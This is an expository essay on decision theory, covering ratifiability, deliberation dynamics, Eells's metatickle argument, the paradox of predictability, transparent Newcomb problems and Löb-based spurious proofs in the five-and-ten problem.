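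Suppose an agent has decided to take one box, and the Predictor is right 99 percent of the time about what people decide. She would then give the million a probability of 0.99. Taking one box would be worth $990,000 and switching to both $991,000, so one-boxing fails the test. If she has instead decided to take both boxes, doing so is worth $11,000 and switching to one is worth $10,000, so two-boxing passes. An evidential decision theorist who accepts the test will therefore take both boxes.

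This result depends on a gap between deciding and acting. Jeffrey assumes that the Predictor forecasts the decision but cannot foresee a last-moment departure from it. If the Predictor could foresee such departures, someone who decided on one box and then took both would probably find the opaque box empty. One-boxing would then pass and two-boxing would fail, which reverses the verdicts.

For the man in Damascus, neither city is ratifiable. Whichever one he decides on, he would then prefer the other, so neither "Damascus" nor "Aleppo" is a fixed point. Harper pointed out that a random choice can pass where both cities fail. If travel costs nothing, tossing a fair coin between them is ratifiable. But that doesn't help in an earlier version by Paul Weirich, in which Death would know that the man had used a random method, and would come and find him wherever he was. (Nozick's clause about choosers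 who toss coins serves the same purpose.)

### Deliberating until nothing changes

Brian Skyrms developed a way to follow the man's changing beliefs step by step, which philosophers call deliberation dynamics. The man does the following:

1. He works out the value of each city using his present beliefs.
2. He becomes somewhat more confident that he will do whichever looks better, without becoming certain of it.
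3. He revises his opinion about the appointment book to match.
4. He works out the two values again, and continues until neither city looks better than the other.

Skyrms left open how far the credence should move at each step. He required only that the process "seek the good", meaning that the agent raises his credence in an act only if the act looks better than what he currently expects from the whole situation. Suppose the man shifts his credence by 0.1 for each unit by which one city beats the other, and starts 10 percent confident that he will go to Aleppo.

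| Evaluation | Credence in Aleppo | Probability that the book says Aleppo | Value of Aleppo | Value of Damascus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.10 | 0.18 | 7.20 | 1.80 |
| Second | 0.64 | 0.61 | 2.88 | 6.12 |
| Third | 0.32 | 0.35 | 5.47 | 3.53 |
| Fourth | 0.51 | 0.51 | 3.92 | 5.08 |
| Fifth | 0.39 | 0.42 | 4.85 | 4.15 |
| Equilibrium | 0.4375 | 0.45 | 4.50 | 4.50 |

He overshoots each time, but by less and less. If he moved by 0.02 per unit, he would approach 7/16 from below without overshooting. If he moved by 0.125, he would alternate between 0.10 and 0.775 forever. As Armendt explains, an agent who adjusts continuously is sure to reach equilibrium in this problem, while one who adjusts in separate steps may need to make them progressively smaller.

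In *No Regrets*, Arntzenius (2007) used Brouwer's fixed-point theorem to show that an equilibrium, a set of credences that the agent's revision rule leaves unchanged, exists if there are finitely many acts and states and small changes in the agent's credences lead to only small changes in the revised ones. The man can therefore find a fixed point at an intermediate probability of going to Aleppo, even though no outright prediction such as "I will go to Aleppo" is one.

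### What to do when both options are equally good

At equilibrium, the man has no reason to prefer either city, but he must still choose one. Arntzenius proposes that the man's "mixed decision" simply consists in ending his deliberation 7/16 confident that he will go to Aleppo and 9/16 confident that he will stay. Arntzenius starts from the maxim that a rational person should not be able to foresee that she will regret her decision. A two-boxer in Newcomb's problem satisfies this maxim, because she still prefers both boxes once she knows she will take them. A man who settles on Aleppo violates it, because once he is sure he will go, he wishes he were staying.

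Decision theory would then assess the man's beliefs about his acts without determining which act is rational. Arntzenius admits that this is "odd, to say the least". A more natural reading of a mixed decision is that the man leaves the choice to a randomising device, but Arntzenius replies that people seldom have one, and that having one would change their options.

His main example is Johnny, who can press a button that kills all psychopaths. Pressing it is worth 10 to Johnny if he isn't a psychopath and −100 if he is, and leaving it alone is worth 0. Johnny thinks there is only a 1 percent chance that he is a psychopath, so pressing looks worth 8.9. But he also thinks that 90 percent of people who would press are psychopaths, and that nobody who refrains is. If he became sure that he would press, its value would fall to −89. The two options tie when the probability that he is a psychopath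 is 1/11, which makes his credence in pressing 10/99, or about 10 percent. (Arntzenius gives 9/110 and 10/110, but pressing would then still be worth 1, so Johnny would not yet be at equilibrium.)

Joyce also thinks the agent should deliberate until reaching equilibrium, but for a different reason. He holds that one should use all freely available relevant information before choosing, and each round of deliberation provides more until the options have equal value. The agent then picks one of the tied options. The agent may well regret that choice, but would have had the same grounds for regretting the other.

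Armendt requires less of a rational agent. He holds that causal decision theory gives correct advice at every moment, relative to what the agent believes at that moment. A man who has to leave now and thinks the book lists Damascus is therefore rational to go to Aleppo, even though further thought would have made him doubt it. Armendt notes that the three accounts hardly differ in practice, because anyone who recognises this kind of problem can skip the arithmetic and "just pick".

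### Why critics are dissatisfied

Picking one of the options destroys the equilibrium. Once the man notices that he has picked Aleppo, his credence in going is close to one, and Damascus looks better by nearly 9. If he still has time to think, he has to start deliberating again. He also can't know how he breaks ties. If he knew that he always stays at home in a tie, he would predict that he will stay, and he could no longer be 7/16 confident that he will go. The equilibrium lasts only as long as he doesn't know how the last step of his decision will go. This limits how completely a causal decision theorist in his position can predict himself, but it doesn't make the choice unfree.

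Another complaint is that causal decision theory permits too much. The philosopher Andy Egan imagined Mary, a good shot who is deciding whether to shoot her rival. Hitting him would be worth 10 to her, missing −10, and not shooting 0. She knows that a certain brain lesion tends to cause both murder attempts and bad aim. Since she doubts that she will shoot, she thinks she probably lacks the lesion and would hit, so the theory at first favours shooting. Egan and the people he consulted found it clear that she should not shoot.

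Armendt replies that this intuition comes from stopping after one step. Mary leans towards shooting, infers that she probably has the lesion, and now prefers not to shoot, as causal decision theory recommends given that belief. But if she goes on to predict that she won't shoot, she has reason to think that her aim is good after all. Armendt thinks Egan gives no reason for ending her deliberation after the first step. This explanation of the intuition is plausible, but it won't satisfy someone who has followed every step and still thinks that shooting is wrong, since the theory ranks shooting and not shooting equally at equilibrium.

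Arif Ahmed's "Dicing with Death" (2014) raises a more serious difficulty. Suppose somebody offers the man, for a fee of 0.1, a coin whose toss the book can't predict. If he uses the coin to choose his city, he has an even chance of survival, and the toss is worth 4.4 after subtracting the fee and the average cost of travel. According to causal decision theory, each city is worth 4.5 at equilibrium, so he should refuse. Yet he believes the book is 90 percent likely to have his destination right. If many people in his position refuse the coin and 7/16 of them go to Aleppo, they will average about 0.56.

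A causal decision theorist can reply that the coin doesn't alter what is in the book, and that people who refuse the coin do badly because Death is good at predicting them. Two-boxers say much the same when critics point out that one-boxers leave with more money. The reply seems harder to accept here, because two-boxing is better whatever the Predictor did, but refusing the coin isn't better in every case. *Cheating Death in Damascus* takes Ahmed's case to show that causal decision theory includes too few of the ways an outcome can depend on an act.

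There may also be no equilibrium. Wolfgang Schwarz describes a case in which Death is right only 60 percent of the time and neither city is ratifiable, but Death's sister punishes people who stay undecided between them. Arntzenius had already noticed that his proof fails for a Predictor who pays people if and only if they end up uncertain what they will do, because the payment changes abruptly when they reach certainty. He thinks we can set such cases aside because the laws of nature are probably continuous, and no physical system governed by continuous laws could behave like that. Plommer (2015), in *A New Problem with Mixed Decisions*, also argues that in many of these problems Arntzenius's proposal relies on an incorrect way of calculating expected utility, and he tentatively prefers Joyce's.

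### Eells's argument for taking both boxes

Knowing oneself can affect evidential decision theory as well. Ellery Eells argued in the early 1980s that an evidential decision theorist who knows her own motives has no reason to take one box. Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, introduces the idea with a physical sensation. Imagine that your little finger tickles if and only if the Predictor has put the million in the box. Once you have checked your finger, you know what is in the box, and your choice can't tell you anything more about it. In symbols, with M for the million's being in the box, A for the act and T for the tickle,

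P(M | A and T) = P(M | T).

Nobody has such a finger, but Eells thought that a rational agent always has something equally good. His argument runs as follows:

- Some feature of the chooser must lie behind both the forecast and the choice, or the Predictor would have nothing to go on.
- In a rational person, this feature can influence the choice only by giving her beliefs and desires that make one option look best.
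- She can find out what her beliefs and desires are.
- Once she has, her choice is no further evidence about the hidden feature, and so none about the box.

He called this knowledge of one's own beliefs and desires a "metatickle". An agent who has this knowledge assigns the same probability to the million whichever option she considers, so two-boxing is worth $1,000 more than one-boxing and the two decision theories agree. Nozick's man was in a similar position when he noticed, before choosing a career, that he liked academic life.

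The argument doesn't say when the agent learns her motives, and they may change as she thinks. Jeffrey said that the ones that count are those she has at the end of deliberation. Skyrms then tried to model how an evidential decision theorist would get there, and found that she could become stuck. The difference between her two options is

value of one-boxing − value of two-boxing = $1,000,000 × [P(M | one box) − P(M | two boxes)] − $1,000.

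One-boxing therefore looks better when the gap between the two conditional probabilities is more than 0.001. In Skyrms's model, the gap is wide while she is undecided and closes as she becomes certain of either act, because by then she knows her own state of mind. If she starts undecided, one-boxing looks better, so she becomes more confident that she will do it. The gap narrows until, just before she is certain, it reaches 0.001 and the options tie. If she became any more confident, two-boxing would look better and her confidence that she will one-box would fall.

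For example, suppose the gap is 3.92x(1 − x), where x is her confidence that she will take one box. The gap is 0.98 when she is evenly divided, and she gets stuck when she is about 99.97 percent confident that she will take one box. She ends up taking both only if she starts with less than about 0.03 percent confidence in one-boxing. Skyrms said that such an agent is never free of "nagging Eellsian doubts".

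Eells answered that people also feel some urgency to reach a decision, which would break the tie. Huttegger objects that this amounts to a new decision theory, because an agent's impatience would then help determine her choice without being one of her preferences about outcomes. He instead changes Skyrms's assumption that the gap closes only as the agent becomes certain what she will do. She can learn about her motives while she is still undecided, so Huttegger lets the gap keep closing for as long as she deliberates. She may lean towards one box at first, and even reach the point where the options tie, but her choice is still correlated with the box's contents there, so she has more to learn by deliberating. As she learns it, the gap falls below 0.001 and she switches to taking both boxes.

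### What a Predictor might know that the agent does not

All this assumes that the agent's beliefs and desires eventually contain everything that the Predictor used. David Lewis accepted that Eells's argument works for a fully rational agent, if being fully rational includes knowing oneself, and concluded that such an agent can't face a Newcomb problem. But he thought that decision theory should also advise people whose choices are influenced by things other than their beliefs and desires, or who can't tell exactly how strong their desires are. Huttegger replies that we should compare two theories by looking at the best version of each, used by someone capable of using it.

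Huttegger nonetheless concedes that evidential and causal decision theory may still give different recommendations. A chooser may reasonably believe that the Predictor knows more than she does about how she makes decisions. Her act is then still evidence about what is in the box, even after she has deliberated, and evidential decision theory may still recommend one-boxing. Huttegger says that such a chooser doesn't expect to act with "integrity", by which he means choosing only from her beliefs, her desires and a decision rule she endorses. She has to regard part of her own decision-making as an observer would. A causal decision theorist in this position still takes both boxes, but she can't assume that her reasons fully explain her choice.

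A Predictor gains only a limited advantage over a person by knowing her well. If it foresees which argument will persuade her, she will know this too once she is persuaded, and her choice will give her no further evidence about the prediction. The objection to Eells therefore requires an influence on her choice that she can't detect even at the end of deliberation, such as a desire stronger than she realises or a habit that overrides her reasons when she acts. An ideal agent might have no such hidden influences, but most people probably have some.

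Even a weak influence would be enough. A gap of 0.001 corresponds to a Predictor who is right 50.05 percent of the time, the threshold from the opening section. Suppose that, given everything the chooser knows about her motives, the Predictor would still be right 51 percent of the time, whichever option she takes. The gap is then 0.02, and evidential decision theory favours taking one box by $19,000.

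## What happens when the chooser is told the prediction

If a Predictor tells the chooser its forecast, she may decide to do the opposite, and the Predictor may lose the advantage of knowing more about her than she does. Scriven (1965), in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, argued that even a predictor with complete information can't forecast the decision of someone who is determined to prove the forecast wrong. Philosophers call this puzzle the paradox of predictability.

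### A device that does the opposite

A machine can produce the paradox too. *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences* (Ismael, 2019) describes a box with a green light and a red light. When someone feeds the box a forecast of which light it will flash, it flashes the other one.

| Forecast fed to the box | Light that flashes | Is the forecast correct? |
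|---|---|---|
| Green | Red | No |
| Red | Green | No |

If P is the forecast and A is what the box does, a correct forecast requires A = P, but the wiring makes A = not-P. The box is a counterpredictive device, a mechanism that takes a prediction of its behaviour as input and does the opposite. It is deterministic. *Free will and the paradox of predictability* (Syrakos, 2024) presents one as a short computer program. The user types in "true" or "false" as a forecast of the program's choice, and the program prints the other word. Even a user who has read the code and understands exactly how it works cannot type in a correct forecast.

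The puzzle comes from an idea of the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. In 1814 he imagined an intellect that knew all the forces in nature and the positions of everything at one moment. If determinism is true, the whole future follows from such information, so this intellect should be able to forecast what the box will do. Yet if it has to tell the box, it will be wrong. *Does deliberation limit prediction?* traces the conflict to three assumptions that can't all be true:

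- Some process correctly predicts the outcome of every process.
- Some process always does something other than what it hears predicted.
- Someone can feed the first process's prediction to the second.

An observer can still predict the box correctly if the prediction is kept from it. Suppose a computer must feed the box a forecast by noon, and its programmers have told it to enter "green" if it can't find a correct answer. It won't find one. An observer in the next room who knows this can write "red", seal it in an envelope and be right. The computer can work this out too. It can store "red" in its memory and still enter "green", because entering "red" would only make the green light flash. It is therefore possible to know what the box will do, but not to feed it a correct forecast.

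### Time, position and computation

In Scriven's own version, the device isn't told the prediction. As Ismael describes it, the device has the same information as the predictor, works out the prediction itself and then does the opposite. Lewis and Richardson (1966), in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability*, replied that both calculations take time. The predictor has to work out everything the device will do, including the device's calculation, so it needs more steps than the device. But the device has to reproduce the predictor's calculation and then act, so it needs more steps than the predictor. Either could have enough time to beat a given opponent, but they can't both have enough. A program that tries to simulate the decision it is currently making fails for much the same reason.

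This is a good reply to Scriven, but it doesn't help a predictor who must announce its forecast. Ismael points out that such a predictor can have as much time and computing power as it likes, because the device only has to wait for the answer. (Agents that derive the prediction themselves raise further problems of logic.)

Stefan Rummens and Stefaan Cuypers revived the puzzle in 2010. Takács (2025), in *One Approach to the Necessary Conditions of Free Will*, reports that on their account a forecast is bound to fail only if three conditions all hold: the predictor is part of the physical universe, the device learns the forecast, and the device acts against it. The forecast fails even though they give the predictor unlimited information and computing power, because the announcement is a physical event that helps cause the event it describes. An observer outside the universe whose forecasts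 did not affect anything in it could predict everything correctly.

This seems to be the correct explanation of the announced case, although being inside the universe isn't enough to make a predictor fail. The observer with the sealed envelope is inside it too. Syrakos, who finds their explanation mostly correct, gives a version in algebra. If x = 1, anyone can state the value of x. But suppose that stating an answer p changes the equation to

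x = 1 + p.

A correct answer requires p = x, and therefore x = 1 + x, which no number satisfies. The person answering knows everything about the equation, but the rule for giving an answer makes every answer wrong.

Victor Gijsbers offers a more general diagnosis, which Takács accepts. Gijsbers thinks the paradox of predictability has the same structure as Alan Turing's proof that no program can determine, for every program and every input, whether that program will eventually stop. If such a program existed, somebody could write a second program that runs the first to predict whether the second will stop, and then does the opposite. On Gijsbers's account, the paradox depends on whether the device can carry out the predictor's procedure. If it can, he argues, even an observer outside the universe who uses that procedure will fail.

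Syrakos objects that Turing's result is about what a program will ever do, with no limit on time. To find out what a program will do in its first million steps, one can run it for a million steps. The box with two lights acts within a short, known time, so Turing's theorem doesn't prevent a silent observer from predicting it. Gijsbers's argument fits Scriven's version better, where the device calculates the forecast for itself. The device then needs enough time to finish the calculation, which is the condition that Lewis and Richardson questioned.

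### Can anything inside the universe know enough?

Ismael denies that any part of the universe could have the information that Laplace imagined. In Newton's physics, a list of past events, however long, doesn't settle what happens next, because something missing from it might exert a force. The future follows only if the list is complete, and nobody can establish that it is complete just by adding more items. Special relativity imposes a different limit, because nothing travels faster than light. Suppose the box will flash one minute after the computer enters its forecast. A pulse of light that is 17 million kilometres away when the computer enters the forecast could reach the box in time to disturb it, but no information about the pulse could have reached the computer by then.

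This is a good reason to doubt that Laplace's intellect could exist. But it doesn't explain why the box defeats every announcement, since people can predict simple machines without knowing the state of the universe. Ismael's other point explains it better. To predict the flash, the computer would have to predict its own forecast, and each time it did, it would have to change the forecast.

Dorst (2022), in *Laws, Melodies, and the Paradox of Predictability*, objects that a predictor doesn't need to know that its information is complete. It could correctly guess the state of the universe and the laws of nature. Or it could live in a simpler universe, made of a grid of cells with clearly marked edges, and visit every cell. Dorst asks what would then prevent it from making a correct prediction.

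In Dorst's main example, Avi has made an educated guess about the laws and about the state of the universe at some past moment. Her colleague Trey plans to use her guess to calculate what a counterpredictive device will do, and then to give the device this prediction, which will make it do the opposite. If Trey calculates correctly, Avi's guess must have been wrong, and it would have been wrong however she had changed it. Dorst finds this very strange if her guess is about laws that already exist and a past that is over, because Trey's plans have nothing to do with either.

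Dorst's solution is Humeanism about laws of nature, the view that laws are summaries of everything that ever happens. Opponents think that laws govern or produce what happens. If laws are summaries, they partly summarise what Trey's device does, so Avi's guess helps to determine what she is guessing about. Dorst compares her to someone who has to identify a tune on a piano by playing a note that itself changes the tune. He admits that this solution has a drawback. It requires a theory of time on which the future is not yet real, because if future events already exist, so does the complete summary. Such theories seem to conflict with relativity.

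Dorst's argument assumes that Trey calculates correctly and enters the result. But Trey is part of the universe, so if determinism holds and Avi's guess is true, the guess entails which colour Trey will enter and that the device will flash the other one. So Trey won't enter a correct result. He may make a slip, run out of time or enter something other than what he calculated, and Avi's guess can still be true. It takes no conspiracy to make Trey fail every time, because a complete calculation has to include the colour he will enter, and whichever colour that is, the forecast will be wrong. The paradox therefore gives us little reason to prefer one theory of laws to another.

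### MacKay's argument that no prediction is binding

Donald MacKay, a British brain researcher, used announced predictions to defend free choice in a deterministic world. He argued in the 1960s that even a perfect forecast of a person's choice would not be one that she had to accept. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Suppose the chooser's brain works like clockwork, and observers learn its complete state without disturbing it. They work out what she will do.
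2. Her beliefs depend on the state of her brain. If she came to believe the forecast, her brain would no longer be in the state from which the observers began.
3. They might allow for this, and look for a forecast that would be correct if she believed it.
4. Even if they found one, it would describe her brain correctly only if she did believe it. If she rejected it, her brain would be in a different state and she would have made no mistake.

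MacKay concluded that the chooser is never unconditionally bound to believe a complete forecast of her choice, and that the choice is in this sense "logically indeterminate" until she makes it. He didn't mean that the choice has no causes.

The main objection, which critics such as the philosopher Adolf Grünbaum pressed in the early 1970s, is that MacKay's argument doesn't make the future any less settled. If the observers keep their forecast in a sealed envelope, it is still true, whatever the chooser would be right to believe. People who worry about determinism are worried about what will happen, and MacKay has only shown a limit on what the chooser can be told.

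MacKay's argument also works better for brain states than for choices. Any new belief changes her brain in some way, but it may not change whether she takes one box or two. If she will take both boxes whatever anyone tells her, the prediction "two boxes" is a fixed point, and she would be mistaken to reject it. The argument does show that she can't treat a forecast as binding merely because it was correct before she heard it.

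### Whether anything follows about freedom

Takács thinks the paradox removes the greatest obstacle to free will. She doesn't try to define free will, but she assumes that an act isn't free if a predictor could calculate it in advance. She uses "scientific determinism" for the thesis that a predictor within the universe could, in principle, calculate every event. In her view, the paradox refutes this thesis, so one necessary condition of freedom is met.

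Takács adapts MacKay's argument to Peter, a man who predicts his own decision, to show that the problem isn't limited to devices that do the opposite of what is predicted. Peter's computer takes in the laws L and his brain state S, which together entail a forecast P of his decision. Reading P on the monitor puts his brain in a new state S′, and L and S′ entail a forecast P′. Takács concludes that Peter can never calculate his own decision, because he can always contradict the result.

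The last step doesn't follow, because P′ can be the same as P even if S′ differs from S. Peter's brain changes when he reads "you will take both boxes", but he may take both boxes anyway. And even if Takács has refuted scientific determinism, the past and the laws may still fix a single future, which was the threat to freedom in the picture of forking paths. Her necessary condition is also doubtful. If a friend who knows a woman is honest correctly predicts that she will refuse a bribe, her refusal seems no less free.

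Syrakos agrees with Takács that a physical system can't fully predict itself. In one argument, he supposes that a computer, after running for a time t, has worked out its complete state at time 2t. At 2t it will have worked out its state at 4t, so its prediction for 2t must already contain its prediction for 4t. It must also contain the predictions for 8t, 16t and so on, and no finite memory could hold them all. But he denies that this limit on self-prediction implies anything about freedom.

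Syrakos's main illustration is a row of five dominoes, with a heavy block that fits into either of two slots beyond the last one. The block props up the last domino if it is in the near slot and lets it fall if it is in the far slot. Someone knocks over the first domino and asks you to predict what will happen to the last. You must put the block in the near slot to predict that the domino will fall and in the far slot to predict that it will stand, so either prediction will be wrong. Without the word "predict", the task is to put the block where it holds the domino up and have the domino fall. The laws of this small universe rule that out, so Syrakos concludes that the paradox arises because determinism allows no freedom, rather than because it allows some.

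He is right that the paradox reveals no gap in determinism, and dominoes are enough to produce it. His claim that it has no bearing on freedom depends on his view of freedom. He thinks that any free will compatible with determinism would only superficially resemble what people mean by the term. A compatibilist rejects this and isn't looking for a gap in determinism. She can use the paradox against a narrower fear, that if determinism is true, a person who learned what she was going to do would do it against her will. Ismael holds that people can override any prediction they hear, that determinism doesn't threaten this ability, and that it captures much of what we mean by being free.

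But the box with two lights has this ability too, and nobody thinks it is free. A person, unlike the box, can ask whether she has a reason to defy the forecast.

### When a public prediction can come true

Many people who hear a forecast react to it, but most are not trying to defeat it. Herbert Simon showed in 1954 that an election forecaster can sometimes allow for this reaction and publish a figure that comes true. Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani made the same argument that year for economic forecasts.

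Suppose a newspaper announces that a candidate will receive a share p of the vote, and some of her supporters stay at home if her victory looks safe. Let the share she actually receives be

f(p) = 0.8 − 0.5p.

| Announced share | Actual share |
|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 0.6 | 0.5 |
| 0.533 | 0.533 |

The forecast comes true if p = f(p). Here f(p) = 0.8 − 0.5p, so 1.5p = 0.8 and p is about 0.533. This is a fixed point, like the radio's forecast of 6,000 bathers.

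Such a figure exists whenever the response is continuous, meaning that a small change in the announcement makes only a small change in the result. The actual share must lie between 0 and 1, so it is at least as high as an announcement of 0 and at most as high as an announcement of 1. At some announcement in that range, the two must be equal. To find it, the newspaper needs to know how voters respond to polls as well as whom they prefer. In this example it could also find the figure by publishing one correction after another, because each correction halves the error. If voters reacted more than twice as strongly, the error would grow with each correction, even though a fixed point would still exist.

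Without continuity there may be no fixed point. *Does deliberation limit prediction?* describes a rebel called Bob, who refuses to do something if anyone predicts it with a probability of 50 percent or more, and does it if the predicted probability is lower. Letting the forecaster announce probabilities doesn't help with Bob, because any probability it announces will be wrong. It would help with a milder rebel who, on hearing the probability p, acted with probability 1 − p, since an announcement of 50 percent would then be accurate.

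Someone can respond as Bob does without being a rebel. With access to Death's appointment book, the man in Damascus would go to Aleppo if it listed Damascus and stay in Damascus if it listed Aleppo. He only wants to live, but his choice would make either entry wrong.

### Newcomb's problem with both boxes transparent

Now suppose that both of Newcomb's boxes are transparent. The usual rules apply, so the chooser learns the forecast by seeing whether the million is there. (In MacAskill's Bomb, the agent also knows the prediction before it acts.)

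A Predictor who wants to be right has to consider how she would respond to each sight. There are four possibilities:

| If she sees the million | If she sees an empty box | Forecasts that come true | What she leaves with |
|---|---|---|---|
| One box | One box | One-boxing only | $1,000,000 |
| Both boxes | Both boxes | Two-boxing only | $1,000 |
| One box | Both boxes | Either | $1,000,000 or $1,000 |
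| Both boxes | One box | Neither | $1,001,000 or $0 |

The chooser in the last row is a counterpredictive device. The Predictor can't be right about her under these rules, however well it knows her. It could be right if it instead filled the box if and only if it expected her to take one box on seeing the million. Its forecast would then be about how she responds to a full box, so her response to an empty one couldn't make it false. It would correctly leave the box empty, and she would take only that box and get nothing.

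Causal and evidential decision theory agree once the chooser has looked. Her act can't change the contents, and it gives her no further evidence about them because she can already see them. Both theories therefore recommend taking both boxes whatever she sees, as Schmidtz and Wright said they would. This puts her in the second row, and a good Predictor leaves her box empty. People who would leave the extra thousand behind find the million in the box. Defenders of either theory can repeat the two-boxer's reply that the situation rewards irrationality, but that reply now applies to evidential decision theory as well.

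The chooser in the second row still has a choice. After seeing that the box is empty, she can take it alone, which would make the Predictor wrong. Proving that she can would cost her $1,000, and the Predictor expects her to think that isn't worth it.

### How a true announcement can steer the chooser

The chooser in the third row does whatever she sees forecast. If the Predictor shows her the million, she will take one box, and if it shows her an empty box, she will take both. Either forecast would be correct, so the Predictor can choose the one whose effects it prefers without becoming less accurate. A generous Predictor and a mean one could therefore have the same record of correct forecasts.

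Ismael describes the same freedom in a machine that must answer the question "What is the answer to the question that is about to be displayed?" Any answer it displays is correct, so if the answers have different effects on the world, the machine can choose one for its effects and still be correct. Ismael uses the example mainly to explain decisions as self-fulfilling predictions, much as Joyce does. An outside Predictor with several fixed points to choose from is similar to someone making a decision, except that it influences someone else's decision.

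Crowds can have several fixed points too. Suppose that if a newspaper forecasts that a share p of a bank's customers will withdraw their savings, the share who actually do so is

f(p) = 3p² − 2p³.

Setting this equal to p gives p(2p − 1)(p − 1) = 0, so a forecast of 0, one half or 1 comes true. The newspaper can truthfully announce that nobody will withdraw their money or that everybody will. Its choice of announcement decides whether the bank survives, so a forecaster can have a great deal of power even if its forecasts are always correct.

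A Predictor that doesn't mind being wrong can steer the contrary chooser as well. Entering "green" makes the box flash red. Anyone who knows that a person always defies predictions can control her by predicting the opposite of what they want her to do, even though she may feel independent. The only choosers in the table that a Predictor can't steer by what it shows them are the two whose acts don't depend on what they see, and these two are also easy to predict.

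A chooser can protect herself without ignoring every forecast. She might go along with a prediction from someone she trusts and reject one that she learns the Predictor selected to exploit her. Rummens and Cuypers call this ability "take-it-or-leave-it control" over revealed predictions and argue that it is compatible with determinism. This control protects her only if she knows that other forecasts would also have come true. If the mean Predictor's customer believes that the only correct forecast was that she would end up with an empty box, she has no reason to suspect that anyone has influenced her choice.

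## Agents that can prove what they will do

A program that knows its own code can try to derive a forecast of its behaviour itself, without anyone announcing one. It can't finish simulating the decision it is currently making, but one can prove a computation's result without running every step. Even a correct proof of what it will do can lead the program to a bad choice.

### Five dollars or ten

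In the five-and-ten problem, an agent can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and it wants only money. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, a survey of the difficulties facing agents that are part of the world they reason about, write the agent and its surroundings as two short programs. The universe program pays the agent whatever it takes. The agent has the code of both programs (by Kleene's theorem, a program can contain its own text) and does the following:

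1. It spends a long time searching for proofs of statements of the form "if I take the $5, I get x, and if I take the $10, I get y", where x and y can each be 0, 5 or 10.
2. If it finds a proof of such a statement with x greater than y, it takes the $5.
3. Otherwise it takes the $10.

If the search is long enough, the agent always takes the $5, even though the obvious proof gives x = 5 and y = 10.

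The problem starts with how formal logic defines "if". The statement "if p then q" is false only when p is true and q is false. When an agent takes the $5, the statements "if I take the $10, I get nothing" and "if I take the $10, I get $10" are therefore both vacuously true, because the agent doesn't take the $10.

### Löb's theorem

In 1955 the logician Martin Löb proved a theorem about formal systems that can describe their own proofs, such as Peano arithmetic, the usual axioms for the whole numbers. In plain words, if a system can prove "if there is a proof of P, then P is true", then it can prove P. With □P for "P is provable", the theorem is

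□(□P → P) → □P.

Löb's theorem shows that a consistent system can prove "if P is provable, then P" only when it can also prove P. It therefore can't prove this for every statement P, even though one might expect a system to accept that whatever it proves is true.

The proof uses a sentence that refers to itself. Let L be the sentence "if L is provable, then P", and suppose that the system proves "if P is provable, then P". Assume that L is provable. The system can check the proof of L, so it also proves that L is provable. From these two results it proves P, so by our supposition P is true. We have shown that if L is provable, then P. This statement is L itself, so we have proved L. L is therefore provable, and P follows.

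### The argument line by line

Let P now be the statement "if the agent takes the $5, it gets $5, and if it takes the $10, it gets $0".

1. Suppose that P has a proof.
2. The agent searches for long enough to find it. Since 5 is greater than 0, the agent takes the $5.
3. The universe program then pays $5, so the first half of P is true.
4. The agent doesn't take the $10, so the second half of P is vacuously true.
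5. Therefore, if P has a proof, P is true.
6. This reasoning uses only the code of the two programs, so the agent's own formal system can prove line 5.
7. By Löb's theorem, the system can prove P.
8. The agent finds a proof of P and takes the $5.

Line 1 was a supposition, but line 7 no longer depends on it. Demski and Garrabrant call the result a spurious proof. The agent turns down the $10 because it can prove that taking it would yield nothing, and it can prove this because it will turn down the $10. Thinking longer doesn't help, since the agent has made no error to discover.

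Löb's theorem allows proofs of any length, but real programs have limited time and memory. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) proves a version for agents with such limits, so the difficulty isn't confined to ideal reasoners. The same kind of argument can also help programs cooperate. Suppose two programs play the Prisoner's Dilemma, and each cooperates if it proves that the other will. If there is a proof that both cooperate, both will find it and cooperate. Löb's theorem then implies that such a proof exists, so both programs cooperate.

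### A correct proof that spoils the comparison

McDermott's robot R would be blown up if it relied on a forecast that it would save itself and never made a decision. The five-and-ten agent does compare its options, but it uses what it can prove about its own act to derive a useless value for the act it won't perform, and then bases its choice on that value. An agent can therefore predict its own choice correctly, continue to deliberate, and still choose badly.

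Using probabilities instead of proofs brings back the difficulty about act credences. An agent that is certain it won't take the $10 gives that act a probability of zero, so

P($10 payoff | take the $10) = 0/0,

which has no value. Treating conditional probabilities as basic, as Hájek prefers, avoids the division, but it doesn't ensure that the agent assigns a sensible number.

*Thoughts on the 5-10 Problem* shows the mistake in a simpler case. A program can drink coffee, worth 1 to it, or kill itself, worth −100. Its rule is to kill itself if it can prove that it will, and otherwise to drink the coffee. By Löb's theorem, it kills itself. The rule wrongly treats a proof that the program will do something as a reason to do it, and McDermott's alcoholic made the same mistake.

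Some readers think that the five-and-ten agent is rigged. *Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem* objects that a program that acts only on a proof of one arbitrary statement isn't trying to maximise anything. Demski and Garrabrant admit that they cheated slightly by making the $10 the default. A fairer agent would search for any proofs about what the two acts yield, shortest first, and take the better act. It gets the $10 because the natural proofs are very short.

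But its success depends on the universe program being simple. *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (Slepnev, 2012) considers adding a long computation before the universe pays out the $10. The natural proof then has to follow that computation to its end, while the spurious proof can ignore it, so the agent may find the spurious one first. If the long computation ends in a payoff of $0 instead, the agent may take the $5 for a bad reason and be right by luck. The paper also describes an agent that receives proofs from a hostile source. Although the agent checks that each proof is valid, the source still gets it to accept 5 when it could have had 10. Proof length doesn't seem to reliably distinguish sensible conditionals from spurious ones either, since *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* gives a case where one such test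 fails.

People don't seem to have this problem. Someone sure she will take the $10 may find it strange to imagine taking the $5, but she still sees that it would leave her with less money. So being certain of what you will do doesn't have to ruin your choice. Demski and Garrabrant conclude that people do something here that nobody yet understands well enough to program.

### Doing what one has proved one won't do

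Under the best-known repair, an agent that proves it won't do some act does that act at once. Vladimir Nesov devised this rule, known as "playing chicken with the universe", in 2011. *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (Slepnev 2011) applies it to Newcomb's problem. UDT is updateless decision theory, in which an agent asks how the world would go if its algorithm always followed one policy or another.

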